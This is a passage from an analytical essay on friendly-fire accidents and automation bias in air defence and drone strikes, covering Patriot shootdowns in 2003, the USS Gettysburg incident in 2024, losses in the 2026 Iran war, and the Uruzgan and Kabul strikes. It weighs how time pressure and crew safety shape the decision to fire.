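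The Washington Post, by contrast, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account is more detailed, and his team had read the investigators' documents, but he is sympathetic to the soldiers involved. If he is right, the Patriot killed White without anyone deciding to fire at that moment. The soldiers had a few seconds left to abort, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

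### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,500 for each missile. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriots, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which is an error rate of 18 percent. Ding also includes the F-16 incident, which makes the rate three of 12, or 25 percent.

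The error rate looks very different when measured against all the friendly flights. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, or about 0.005 percent. Both figures are correct, but a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are false:

share of alarms that are false = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + real missiles)

The table applies this formula to the 2003 campaign, assuming that the computer detects all nine missiles.

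| Chance that a friendly flight causes a false alarm | Expected false alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

A computer that classified 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly would therefore be wrong in about four of every five alarms. The problem grows with the number of batteries, because each one that sees an aircraft has another chance to misclassify it. The Defense Science Board noted that the roughly 60 batteries in the region could have made millions of these observations. If 20 batteries saw each flight, they would make 820,000 observations. To keep the expected number of false alarms across the whole force to one, each battery could make only one error per 820,000 observations.

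The same computer would deserve much more trust in a heavy missile attack. If an enemy fired 900 missiles while 100 friendly aircraft were flying, and the computer mistook 1 in 100 aircraft for a missile, it would produce one false alarm and 900 real ones. Stopping to question each alarm would do far more harm than good. The Defense Science Board similarly described Patriot's largely automatic procedures as suited to heavy missile attacks but a poor match for Iraq.

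Nobody knows how many false alarms Patriot crews saw in 2003 and correctly ignored. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had shown up as incoming on Patriot radars. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in 1991. If there were many such cases, crews were better at rejecting false alarms than the 18 percent figure suggests, and the computers were worse at avoiding them.

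Nine of the ten US engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were correct, while the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile shot down the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it supports the British board's view that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have reflected what Iraq was likely to fire.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence centre in Texas, asked how soldiers could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent months reading investigators' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

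The investigators concluded that the causes of the shootdowns went back years. Designers had automated as many tasks as they could and left the rest to the operators, without testing whether people could do them. Earlier trials had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct this, and crews did not learn of it in training. Instead, the Army taught soldiers to follow set drills and to trust the system "without question". It also tended to put inexperienced people in important positions.

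Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. Operators can usefully stop a launch only if they can tell when the computer is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, they will either approve everything or interfere at random.

This was automation bias, though the word "bias" may be a little unfair to the crews. They saw the computer's label before forming their own view, unlike the West Point cadets who resisted most wrong AI advice in an experiment. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had little evidence to go on, since its only independent check, the IFF query, seemed to confirm the label.

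Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had a stake in showing that the accidents were predictable. The Defense Science Board separately reached similar conclusions. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that American air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more control over engagements.

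Ding doubts that better training would have helped much. He argues that even experienced operators would have struggled to overrule the computer with faulty IFF and so little time, so the Army should have involved them in designing the software. His argument is more convincing for the F/A-18, where the screens showed a missile that did not exist, than for the Tornado. The British board thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

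The Army had reasons to want speed. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots definitely stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably stopped the ninth, and none of the nine killed anyone in the coalition.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* explains that both systems have a fully autonomous mode because a salvo of missiles can overwhelm human operators. But Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. They attribute the difference to doctrine, training and certification.

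The Patriot also had a crew of two soldiers in a van, while the captain of the Vincennes had a control room full of specialists. More people can catch more of a computer's mistakes, but they can also mislead one another, as the Vincennes's crew did.

How easily a crew should be able to overrule the computer depends on how good the crew's judgment is. If, for example, the computer misclassifies five of 1,000 radar contacts, a crew that corrects four of these mistakes but wrongly overrules the computer on ten other contacts ends up with 11 errors instead of five. If better training cuts the wrong overrides from ten to two, the total falls to three. Giving operators more control without more expertise can therefore make a system less accurate.

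### What changed after 2003

The strictest change came within days, when the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them after White's death from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriots defended.

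This order bears on the risk-removal claim because it made crews hold their fire while they were still in danger. The Air Force could protect its pilots without removing anyone from the batteries, but it had to accept a greater risk to the crews and the troops they were defending. That choice might have led to serious harm if Iraq had kept firing.

Later changes were less drastic. The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With this control on, the battery cannot fire until an operator explicitly agrees, so nobody has to switch launchers between standby and ready. It would have prevented the misunderstanding Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case. The Army also tried a larger command post, modelled on the control room of an Aegis ship, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications.

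The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, neither of which would take up any of a Patriot crew's time.

There is little evidence of how well the American reforms worked. Hawley reported that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during a 2006 test of new Patriot software. But the soldiers in the test had not reached the required standard, so it could not show how much of the problem came from the software and how much from their training. Several years later, the Pentagon's test director said that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events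 did not follow the script.

A period without accidents would not prove much either. At the 2003 rate of one shootdown in 20,500 flights, a force that had made no reforms would have about a 78 percent chance of getting through 5,000 flights without one. When aircraft were lost over Kuwait in 2026, some people still suspected a Patriot first.

### Who seemed to be in danger

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
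|---|---|---|
| What the computer reported | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Who seemed to be in danger | The battery | A battery and the unit it was defending |
| Who made the final human decision | The battery's crew | An officer at the command centre |
| Likely effect of waiting | The computer would probably have reclassified the jet | Uncertain, though an Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort |

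Removing the crew would have made more difference in the Tornado case. A simple calculation shows why. If only lives matter, firing is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

lives lost in a mistaken attack ÷ (lives lost in a mistaken attack + lives saved by stopping a real missile)

Suppose an anti-radiation missile would kill four soldiers at the battery, and losing the radar would lead to one more death, on average, among the troops it protects. Mistakenly shooting down a Tornado would kill two people. The crew should then fire if the alarm is at least 29 percent likely to be real (2 ÷ 7). With nobody at the battery, the threshold rises to 67 percent (2 ÷ 3).

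For the F/A-18, suppose a ballistic missile would kill the same four soldiers and 20 more in the unit they were defending, while a mistake would kill one pilot. Removing the battery's crew raises the threshold for firing only from 4 percent (1 ÷ 25) to about 5 percent (1 ÷ 21). These casualty figures are invented, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values. Removing the crew makes waiting much more attractive when the battery is the main target, but hardly matters when the missile threatens many other people.

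Nobody in the van was making such calculations, however, and the published findings do not record how frightened the crew that shot down the Tornado were. The board emphasised that they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. Operators with the same training might have fired just as quickly from a safe building, though they would have needed a reliable link to the battery, whose communications equipment had not yet arrived. A fully automatic battery would have applied the same broad criteria to the Tornado.

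Competition also explains part of the haste, though indirectly. A ballistic missile already in the air leaves little time, whatever the defender thinks of its rival. But crews also hurried because the Army had prepared for the fastest opponent and carried over procedures suited to a much heavier attack, which it used against a slower enemy that fired nine missiles in a month.

The F/A-18 case does little to support the idea that distance from danger is enough to make people careful. The officer who gave the last order was at the command centre, and the missile seemed to be heading for somebody else. Commanders had already arranged for a second check before each launch. To use that check, the officer needed a clear understanding of what the word "ready" would make the launchers do, not more courage or more safety.

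## Accident investigations: the USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the Iran war in 2026

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like the Vincennes, shot down one American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The returning jets had appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew decided they were missiles. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had believed computers that labelled friendly jets as missiles.

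The US Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. According to Air Force Times, it runs to 152 pages and was overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group. The Navy was therefore investigating itself, as it had in 1988. It blacked out names, punishments and much else, but reporters have published enough of the rest to reconstruct most of the night.

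### The hours before the launches

The cruiser Gettysburg commanded the air defence of the strike group around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December, the Truman's jets carried out the group's first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis hit back sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A US official told TWZ soon after the accident that the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones in the hours before it, and had reports of more drones in the air.

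In response to this attack, commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was so surprised that he called his superiors to object. The first jet his ship later hit was a tanker supporting these defensive flights.

As the jets were returning to the carrier, a change of watch in the Gettysburg's control room roughly coincided with a malfunction in the ship's IFF system and a helicopter landing, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage during the landing because the beam could harm the helicopter. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane that might have filled the gap, had trouble with its own radar.

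The sailors who had just come on watch did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some radio messages about the returning jets went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The radar regained full coverage only shortly before the launches. The crew then saw contacts without a friendly label approaching a carrier that had been under missile attack that night.

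### Two launches in 92 seconds

The cruiser fired at the tanker aircraft at 23:25 GMT on 21 December, which was early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The two airmen aboard thought the missile was heading for a Houthi drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled them from the water.

The ship fired at a second Super Hornet 92 seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The second jet's crew had just seen the first explode. The pilot lit the afterburners and put a hand on the ejection handle, but waited and saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. AP reports instead that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact. If so, someone on the cruiser recognised the mistake while the missile could still be stopped.

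The cruiser was also preparing to fire at a third jet when someone aboard yelled "abort".

Officers on the carrier could have intervened too. At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed that a track the group had taken for an enemy missile was now showing as friendly. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A ship that fires every 92 seconds can launch at four aircraft in that time. Under Scharre's way of estimating the harm from a faulty system, the carrier staff's slow response multiplies the harm caused by the cruiser's crew acting too fast.

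### Faults that had built up over weeks

Most of the faults investigators found existed before the Houthi attack. The last column of the table is a judgment about each fault, not a Navy finding.

| When it arose | Problem | Would an extra minute before firing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deployment | The group cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship | No |
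| Before the deployment | Aegis software had faults in how it handled IFF, on other ships as well | No |
| In the previous 45 days | The cruiser sailed with the strike group on only seven | No |
| In the previous weeks | IFF and the data link kept failing, and reports of this did not reach everyone who needed them | Only if somebody had mentioned the faults |
| That day | The cruiser's officers had no part in planning the strikes, and the watch did not understand when or how the jets would return | Yes, if they had asked the carrier who was still flying |
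| In the last minutes | The watch changed and the radar had reduced coverage | Probably |
| Between the two launches | Sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire | Yes |

The data link, Link 16, carries automatic messages reporting each aircraft's position and identity, so a jet can appear as friendly on a ship's screen without its pilot saying anything. The link was down for about three hours that evening. It had been working again for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, but the investigation still lists a problem with the position messages among the ship's deficiencies.

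The unreported IFF fault probably did the most damage, because it made a missing reply much weaker evidence that a contact was hostile. Suppose 40 friendly aircraft and four enemy missiles come within a ship's reach during a night. If the equipment misses the replies of 1 percent of friendly aircraft, the ship can expect 0.4 friendly aircraft and four missiles to show no reply, so about 91 percent of contacts without a reply are missiles. If a fault raises the missed replies to 30 percent, 12 friendly aircraft will show no reply, and only 25 percent of contacts without a reply are missiles. A crew that does not know about the fault will still put the chance of a missile at about 91 percent. The Gettysburg's crew also believed that all the friendly jets had landed, so they had no reason to think an unknown contact was friendly.

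Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its report. He wrote that when a strike group is under attack, its ships are to kill anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under that rule, a broken IFF system can lead a ship to fire on friendly aircraft. He also wrote that the cruiser's missile system automatically queries a target before each launch and will not fire if the aircraft replies with the correct code. This check takes none of the crew's time, but it fails if the reply is lost inside the ship's computers.

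Eyer thought some people in the strike group had known the jet was friendly. According to his unnamed sources, one operator on the cruiser got a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the computers never delivered the report. On the carrier, a woman announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not insist. The published findings confirm the faults in IFF and the position messages, but not these three episodes. If Eyer is right, someone could have told the captain in a few seconds that the jet was friendly.

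### The verdict on the captain and others

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their conclusion that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had lost track of the situation, partly because of earlier decisions outside his control, and that his team could not help him recover.

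They also faulted people below him. Sailors in the control room lacked training, did not voice doubts and relied too much on the ship's technology. Their automation bias differed from the Patriot crews' because they assumed that working equipment would have labeled a friendly jet. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a "lack of forceful backup", the Navy's term for failing to challenge a mistake firmly enough to stop it. David Carlson of the Sides had blamed himself for much the same thing in 1988.

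Investigators concluded that the captain's superior, the admiral in charge of the strike group, should have stopped the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the group's total accumulated risk. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions.

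Eyer had predicted that the Navy would blame one captain for the accident and move on. He was partly wrong, because Wikoff accepted fault in writing and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. But nobody outside the Navy can tell how it divided the punishment. Hodges left his post in January 2025. The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and says the published report does not state whether the Navy fired him for cause.

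### Whether the crew were short of time

The first news reports suggested that haste might explain the Gettysburg accident. An AP story in Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had previously left sailors only seconds to decide, and The Maritime Executive made the same point about anti-ship missiles.

Investigators disagreed, writing that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators had hindsight, and may have underestimated how hard it is to use a spare minute after hours of missile attacks. Some of the cruiser's sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours. But the 92 seconds between the launches support the investigators' conclusion, because a crew could have used that time to call the carrier and ask what they had just hit.

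The aircraft were also slower than the threat the crew thought it faced. A jet that has slowed to 80 metres per second to land needs about two minutes to cover 10 km, while a cruise missile at 280 metres per second needs 36 seconds. The crew's shortage of time therefore came from a mistaken belief about what was approaching, rather than being inherent or induced, and one accurate report would have ended it.

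Speed can therefore explain only a few of the errors: the failure to ask again before each launch, the unheard calls to cease fire, and perhaps the decision to fire before the new watch had settled in. Without the older faults, the jets would probably have appeared as friendly, and the crew would have had no decision to rush.

Taking the crew off the Gettysburg would have changed little, because the supposed missiles were approaching a carrier with thousands of people aboard. An operator on shore would have seen the same unlabelled contacts and, because Link 16 was in poor condition, might have had a worse connection to the ship.

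### A German warship and an American drone

Ten months earlier, in February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea campaign had fired on an American MQ-9 Reaper by mistake. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. In the Gettysburg case, by contrast, technical faults contributed to the loss of the Super Hornet.

This case differs from the others because a mistake could not have killed anyone in the air. Lin-Greenberg's survey suggests that a commander would fire more readily at an uncrewed aircraft. A friendly drone may also be easier to mistake for an enemy when the enemy is using drones too. But the German commander may not have known that the aircraft was uncrewed, and we can't say that the crew hurried without knowing how long they watched it or which checks they made.

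The Reaper's crew, wherever they were, were safe throughout. Their safety gave them no way to make the warship wait.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

More such losses followed in the war with Iran. Just after 7 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six people aboard ejected and survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command announced an investigation.

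"Air defenses" could mean a Patriot battery, another missile system or a piloted Kuwaiti fighter, so the statement is not evidence that an automatic system failed, or even that one was involved.

The three losses almost certainly had a common cause, such as missing IFF codes, a flight plan that had not reached the Kuwaitis or one person's mistaken belief about the whole formation. If a defender misidentified one friendly jet in 1,000 and each mistake was independent, three in a row would happen one time in a billion. A pilot or a computer could repeat an error in this way, so the pattern doesn't favor either explanation. It does suggest that hurried judgments about each jet in turn don't fully explain the losses.

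### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, CENTCOM gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, Reuters).

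CENTCOM added that the incident followed several drone and missile threats from Iran's Revolutionary Guards against merchant ships and American forces, and that a full investigation was under way. Slayton (2026) writes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

An anonymous US official went slightly further than this statement, telling the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet. KSL's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft*, which carries the AP story, reports that Iranian officials had already said another US aircraft hit it. Iran had an obvious interest in that account, but CENTCOM's preliminary assessment now broadly agrees with it, though such findings can change, as Admiral Crowe's did in 1988.

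According to the official account, an aircraft was responsible for the mistake, not a ship or ground battery, so this loss isn't evidence against automated air defences such as Aegis or Patriot. CENTCOM has not said what type of aircraft it was, how far away it was or how long its crew, if it had one, took to decide. In its two statements, CENTCOM did not blame the AI tools that US forces have used to choose targets in the same war.

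On the same day, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term could also describe a strike on the wrong building, so anyone counting friendly-fire accidents will have to read each statement closely.

An uncrewed boat helped to rescue the F-16's pilot, the second such rescue known from this war. The case for removing people from danger is simple here, because the boat can search under threat of missile fire without putting a crew at risk.

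### Whether uncrewed attackers shorten the defender's decisions

In the Gettysburg, Kuwait and Hormuz cases, the force that made the mistake had reason to expect drones and missiles. These cases therefore test whether one side's uncrewed weapons leave the other less time to decide.

Speed alone does not produce this effect. The table repeats the earlier air defence calculation, with the same interceptor, for several kinds of target. The speeds and detection distances are invented but plausible. The last column assumes that eight identical targets arrive together and that the crew can consider only one at a time.

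| Target | Speed (metres per second) | Detected at | Time to decide | Time for each of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 50 | 60 km | 16 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Slow drone, detected late | 50 | 20 km | 3 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Crewed jet | 309 | 60 km | 2.5 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Sea-skimming cruise missile | 280 | 30 km | 60 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Ballistic missile | 900 | 60 km | 44 seconds | 6 seconds |

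A single slow drone gives a crew more time than a crewed jet does, even if they detect it late. But an attacker who risks only equipment can send many weapons and mix slow ones with fast ones. A crew that cannot yet tell a drone from a cruise missile has to plan for the missile, so they may allow themselves one minute to decide when a drone would have given them 16.

A defender who thinks the target is a missile may also skip the warning call, since there would be no pilot to hear it. The crew of the Vincennes repeatedly warned what they took for a crewed fighter. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the Gettysburg's missile told investigators that no warning came before the shot, according to Business Insider. The Super Hornets' crews spoke English, had working radios and were about to land on a carrier in the same group, so a call might well have identified them in seconds.

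Repeated attacks also wear crews down. Air Force Times cites a chart in the investigation that lists more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces since October 2023, or roughly one every two days. On the night of the accident, there was some confusion about whether the attack was over. Drones can keep coming from a hidden launcher for as long as the supply lasts, whereas pilots eventually have to fly home. A tired crew may use the time it has less effectively.

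These are good reasons to expect an effect, but the cases are weak evidence of one. Kuwait's defenders faced Iranian aircraft as well as drones and missiles. The Vincennes's crew made a similar mistake while expecting a manned F-14, so expecting any kind of attack may be enough to cause such mistakes. Cruise and ballistic missiles have never carried people either, and navies were preparing for mass missile attacks long before cheap drones appeared. Drones have mainly made it possible for a poorly funded force to keep up the pressure for months.

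The other ships in the Truman's group defended themselves against the same drones and missiles during the same hours, but only the Gettysburg fired at the returning jets. More than 30 American surface warships fought in the wider campaign, and apparently no other shot down a friendly aircraft. If uncrewed attacks were enough to cause such mistakes, we would expect more ships to have made them. The comparison is imperfect because the Gettysburg commanded the group's air defence and may have had more occasion to fire than the other ships. It also had an IFF fault that its watch did not know about, and its crew had hardly worked with the carrier.

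According to the investigation, the Houthi attack still contributed to the accident. It put extra American jets in the air, made missiles a plausible explanation for an unknown contact, and gave the captain a reason to fire before confirming what the contact was. The Navy has little control over how many drones an enemy launches, but sailors going off watch can tell their replacements when the IFF is broken.

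## Drone strike records: decisions by crews in no danger

The Gettysburg's crew were defending a carrier, and the Patriot crews of 2003 were defending troops as well as themselves. The crew of an armed drone, by contrast, sit in a ground station, often in Nevada, while their aircraft circles above a target for hours. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory quotes an American officer who commanded such crews boasting, "Time is not our enemy. We own time."

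Drone strikes are the most direct test of the claim that removing people from danger slows their decisions, because drone crews are safe and have the time that air defence crews lack. If the claim is right, drone crews should use that time to check more and hold their fire more often.

Records of how they use it are scarce. Holder (2021) wrote in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that a 2010 strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan was the only armed drone operation that the public could follow in detail. The US military investigated that strike and a later one in Kabul because both killed civilians. Like the airliner cases, these two show how people came to make a mistake, but not how often crews decide correctly.

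### A convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A few kilometres to the north, the crew aboard an AC-130 gunship had spotted vehicles driving towards the village. According to Holder, the crew wanted to attack but could not confirm that the vehicles were hostile, so under the rules of engagement they had to hold their fire. At 5:34 the gunship left because it was short of fuel, and a Predator drone's crew, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, kept watching the vehicles.

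The convoy, which grew to three vehicles, carried more than 30 civilians. Most were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. The Predator crew tracked them for about three and a half hours, roughly 30 times as long as the crew of the Vincennes had between detecting Flight 655 and deciding to fire.

At 8:46, two US Army helicopters destroyed the vehicles. Their crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Village elders counted 23 dead, though American investigators identified 15 or 16.

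The Predator carried a missile but did not fire it, so the case is evidence of how a crew in no danger watches and reports, not of how it shoots. The crew's reports mattered because the ground commander, who had to authorise the strike, could not see the vehicles. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages, but they had no direct contact with the commander's team. Gregory's reconstruction describes what happened to those messages.

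| Time | Analysts' message to the Predator crew | What the crew told the ground team |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36 to 5:38 | At least one child near the vehicles, then two | Two "possible children" and a possible rifle |
| 5:40 | A man helped a child into a vehicle | Possible use of human shields |
| 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving, and are too far away to be flanking the troops | Did not pass this on |
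| After 7:30 | Two possible children, later one adolescent | The same, but described the children as early teens |

The crew saw what looked to them like a scuffle and reported human shields without first asking the analysts. Larry Lewis wrote in a 2018 paper for CNA, a US research organisation, that the ground team did not know the analysts had reported children. The radio record suggests that the team did hear a weaker version of that report. The controller who handled the team's radio contact with aircraft replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

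The crew treated evidence of weapons very differently from evidence of children. The pilot reported a possible rifle at once, but complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. When the crew could see no weapons, they suspected that the men were hiding them under their clothes, but nobody found any in the wreckage.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the ground commander had shown tactical patience but that "the time bought by that patience was wasted". In its summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), U.S. Forces Afghanistan blamed inaccurate reporting by the drone crew and poor analysis at command posts.

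McHale thought the crew had wanted a strike and let this distort their reports. Their squadron commander objected that the controller on the ground had been keen to attack before the crew arrived. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Gregory finds some merit in both views, because the crew adopted a story that others had started and made it more convincing.

Holder offers another explanation, that the crew looked for evidence that would make a strike permissible instead of asking who was in the vehicles. They needed weapons, adult men and a movement they could call hostile, and over several hours they found something to fit each requirement. The rules also allowed American forces to fire in self-defence against an "imminent" attack, but under their definition imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a commander could strike while there was still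 plenty of time to wait.

The analysts were as safe as the crew and saw the same video, yet they were more cautious. One reason may be that the lead analyst worked for a contractor. She told investigators she had to be completely sure of each assessment because the Air Force could complain to her employer. A mistaken report of a weapon could have had worse consequences for her than for the pilot.

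### Fear on the ground

The ground commander had good reason to feel threatened. His base was named after an earlier team commander, whom a roadside bomb had fatally wounded six months before (Gregory, *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, Geographical Imaginations). During the morning, he heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign that an attack was coming. Intercepted messages convinced him that a second group was approaching from the south. The controller was also worried that bad weather would stop helicopters from collecting the team that night.

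The vehicles were about 5.5 km from Khod when the gunship crew first saw them, and between 11 and 21 km away when the helicopters attacked, depending on who measured. Investigators asked several people how long the convoy would have needed to reach the troops.

| Witness | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Ground commander in Khod | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Officer arranging air support at headquarters in Kandahar | 35 to 45 minutes |
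| Leader of the helicopter team | At least two hours |
| Pilot of the second helicopter | About three hours |

For much of the journey, the vehicles rarely exceeded 16 km/h. At that speed they would have needed 48 minutes to cover the 12.8 km that headquarters measured, even on a straight road, though they later sped up. The witnesses gave their estimates after the strike, so hindsight may have influenced them. Still, the person in the most danger thought he had the least time, as the risk-removal claim predicts.

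The drone crew's safety did little to offset his fear, because the crew treated his problem as their own. The pilot told investigators that treating the convoy as a possible flanking force was the most "conservative" call, since it kept the troops safe. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, was surprised because he took "conservative" to mean not firing.

The reported danger also grew as people passed on the request for aircraft. The ground commander had made the request as a precaution, using an unofficial category for troops who expected a fight. By the time it reached the helicopter crews, it described troops who were already fighting. The crews took off believing that a 12-man team was about to be overwhelmed. They couldn't see the Predator's video and relied on what they heard over the radio.

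### Headquarters disagreed about waiting

Senior officers at two headquarters were also far from the convoy. At Bagram, Colonel Gus Benton arrived in his operations centre and asked whether aircraft had already attacked. His deputy defended the ground commander's decision to let the vehicles come closer, but Benton disagreed and telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. He believed the convoy was still approaching Khod, although the video display showed it moving away.

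The commander in Kandahar, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, said he was close to panic after the call. He relaxed when his staff told him how far away the vehicles were, and later recalled that "we felt like we had time". The military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, saw no sign of hostile intent and recommended a show of force. Another unit offered attack helicopters to stop the convoy and search it, and Petit's staff agreed.

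Benton and Petit were equally safe, but only Petit used the time to question the strike. He changed his mind because of a distance on a map and because a lawyer was willing to say that the evidence was too weak.

The plan came too late, because the ground commander did not know about it and cleared the two approaching helicopters to attack. He insisted that he had told headquarters, but investigators found no record of it. The officer running the Kandahar operations centre overnight had been in the job for three weeks and had little training. He had not woken any of his superiors, so most of the discussion took place in the last half hour.

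Petit also had a reason not to follow the vehicles indefinitely. They might reach a group of houses, where the rules strictly limited air strikes. A rule meant to protect civilians in their homes had therefore created a deadline for acting against the convoy. Stopping and searching the vehicles would have met that deadline without killing anyone.

### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State, known as ISIS-K, killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at a gate to Kabul airport during the American evacuation. Three days later, American forces destroyed a car they thought was about to be used in another attack, killing three men and seven children.

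General Kenneth McKenzie, who oversaw US forces in the region, described the surveillance at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about possible attacks. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, so when one arrived at a suspected ISIS-K compound, his forces followed it. They had up to six Reaper drones watching the compound that morning.

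| Time | What the Americans saw | How they interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men leave the car and accept a bag at the suspect compound | A link to attack planners |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs at another compound | Consistent with a report that an ISIS-K leader was delivering supplies |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the car's boot | Explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport, and a man approaches | A fellow conspirator |
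| 16:53 | A missile hits the car | |

The second compound housed the office of Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation. The driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, worked for the organisation, and the supposed explosives were water containers, according to Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*.

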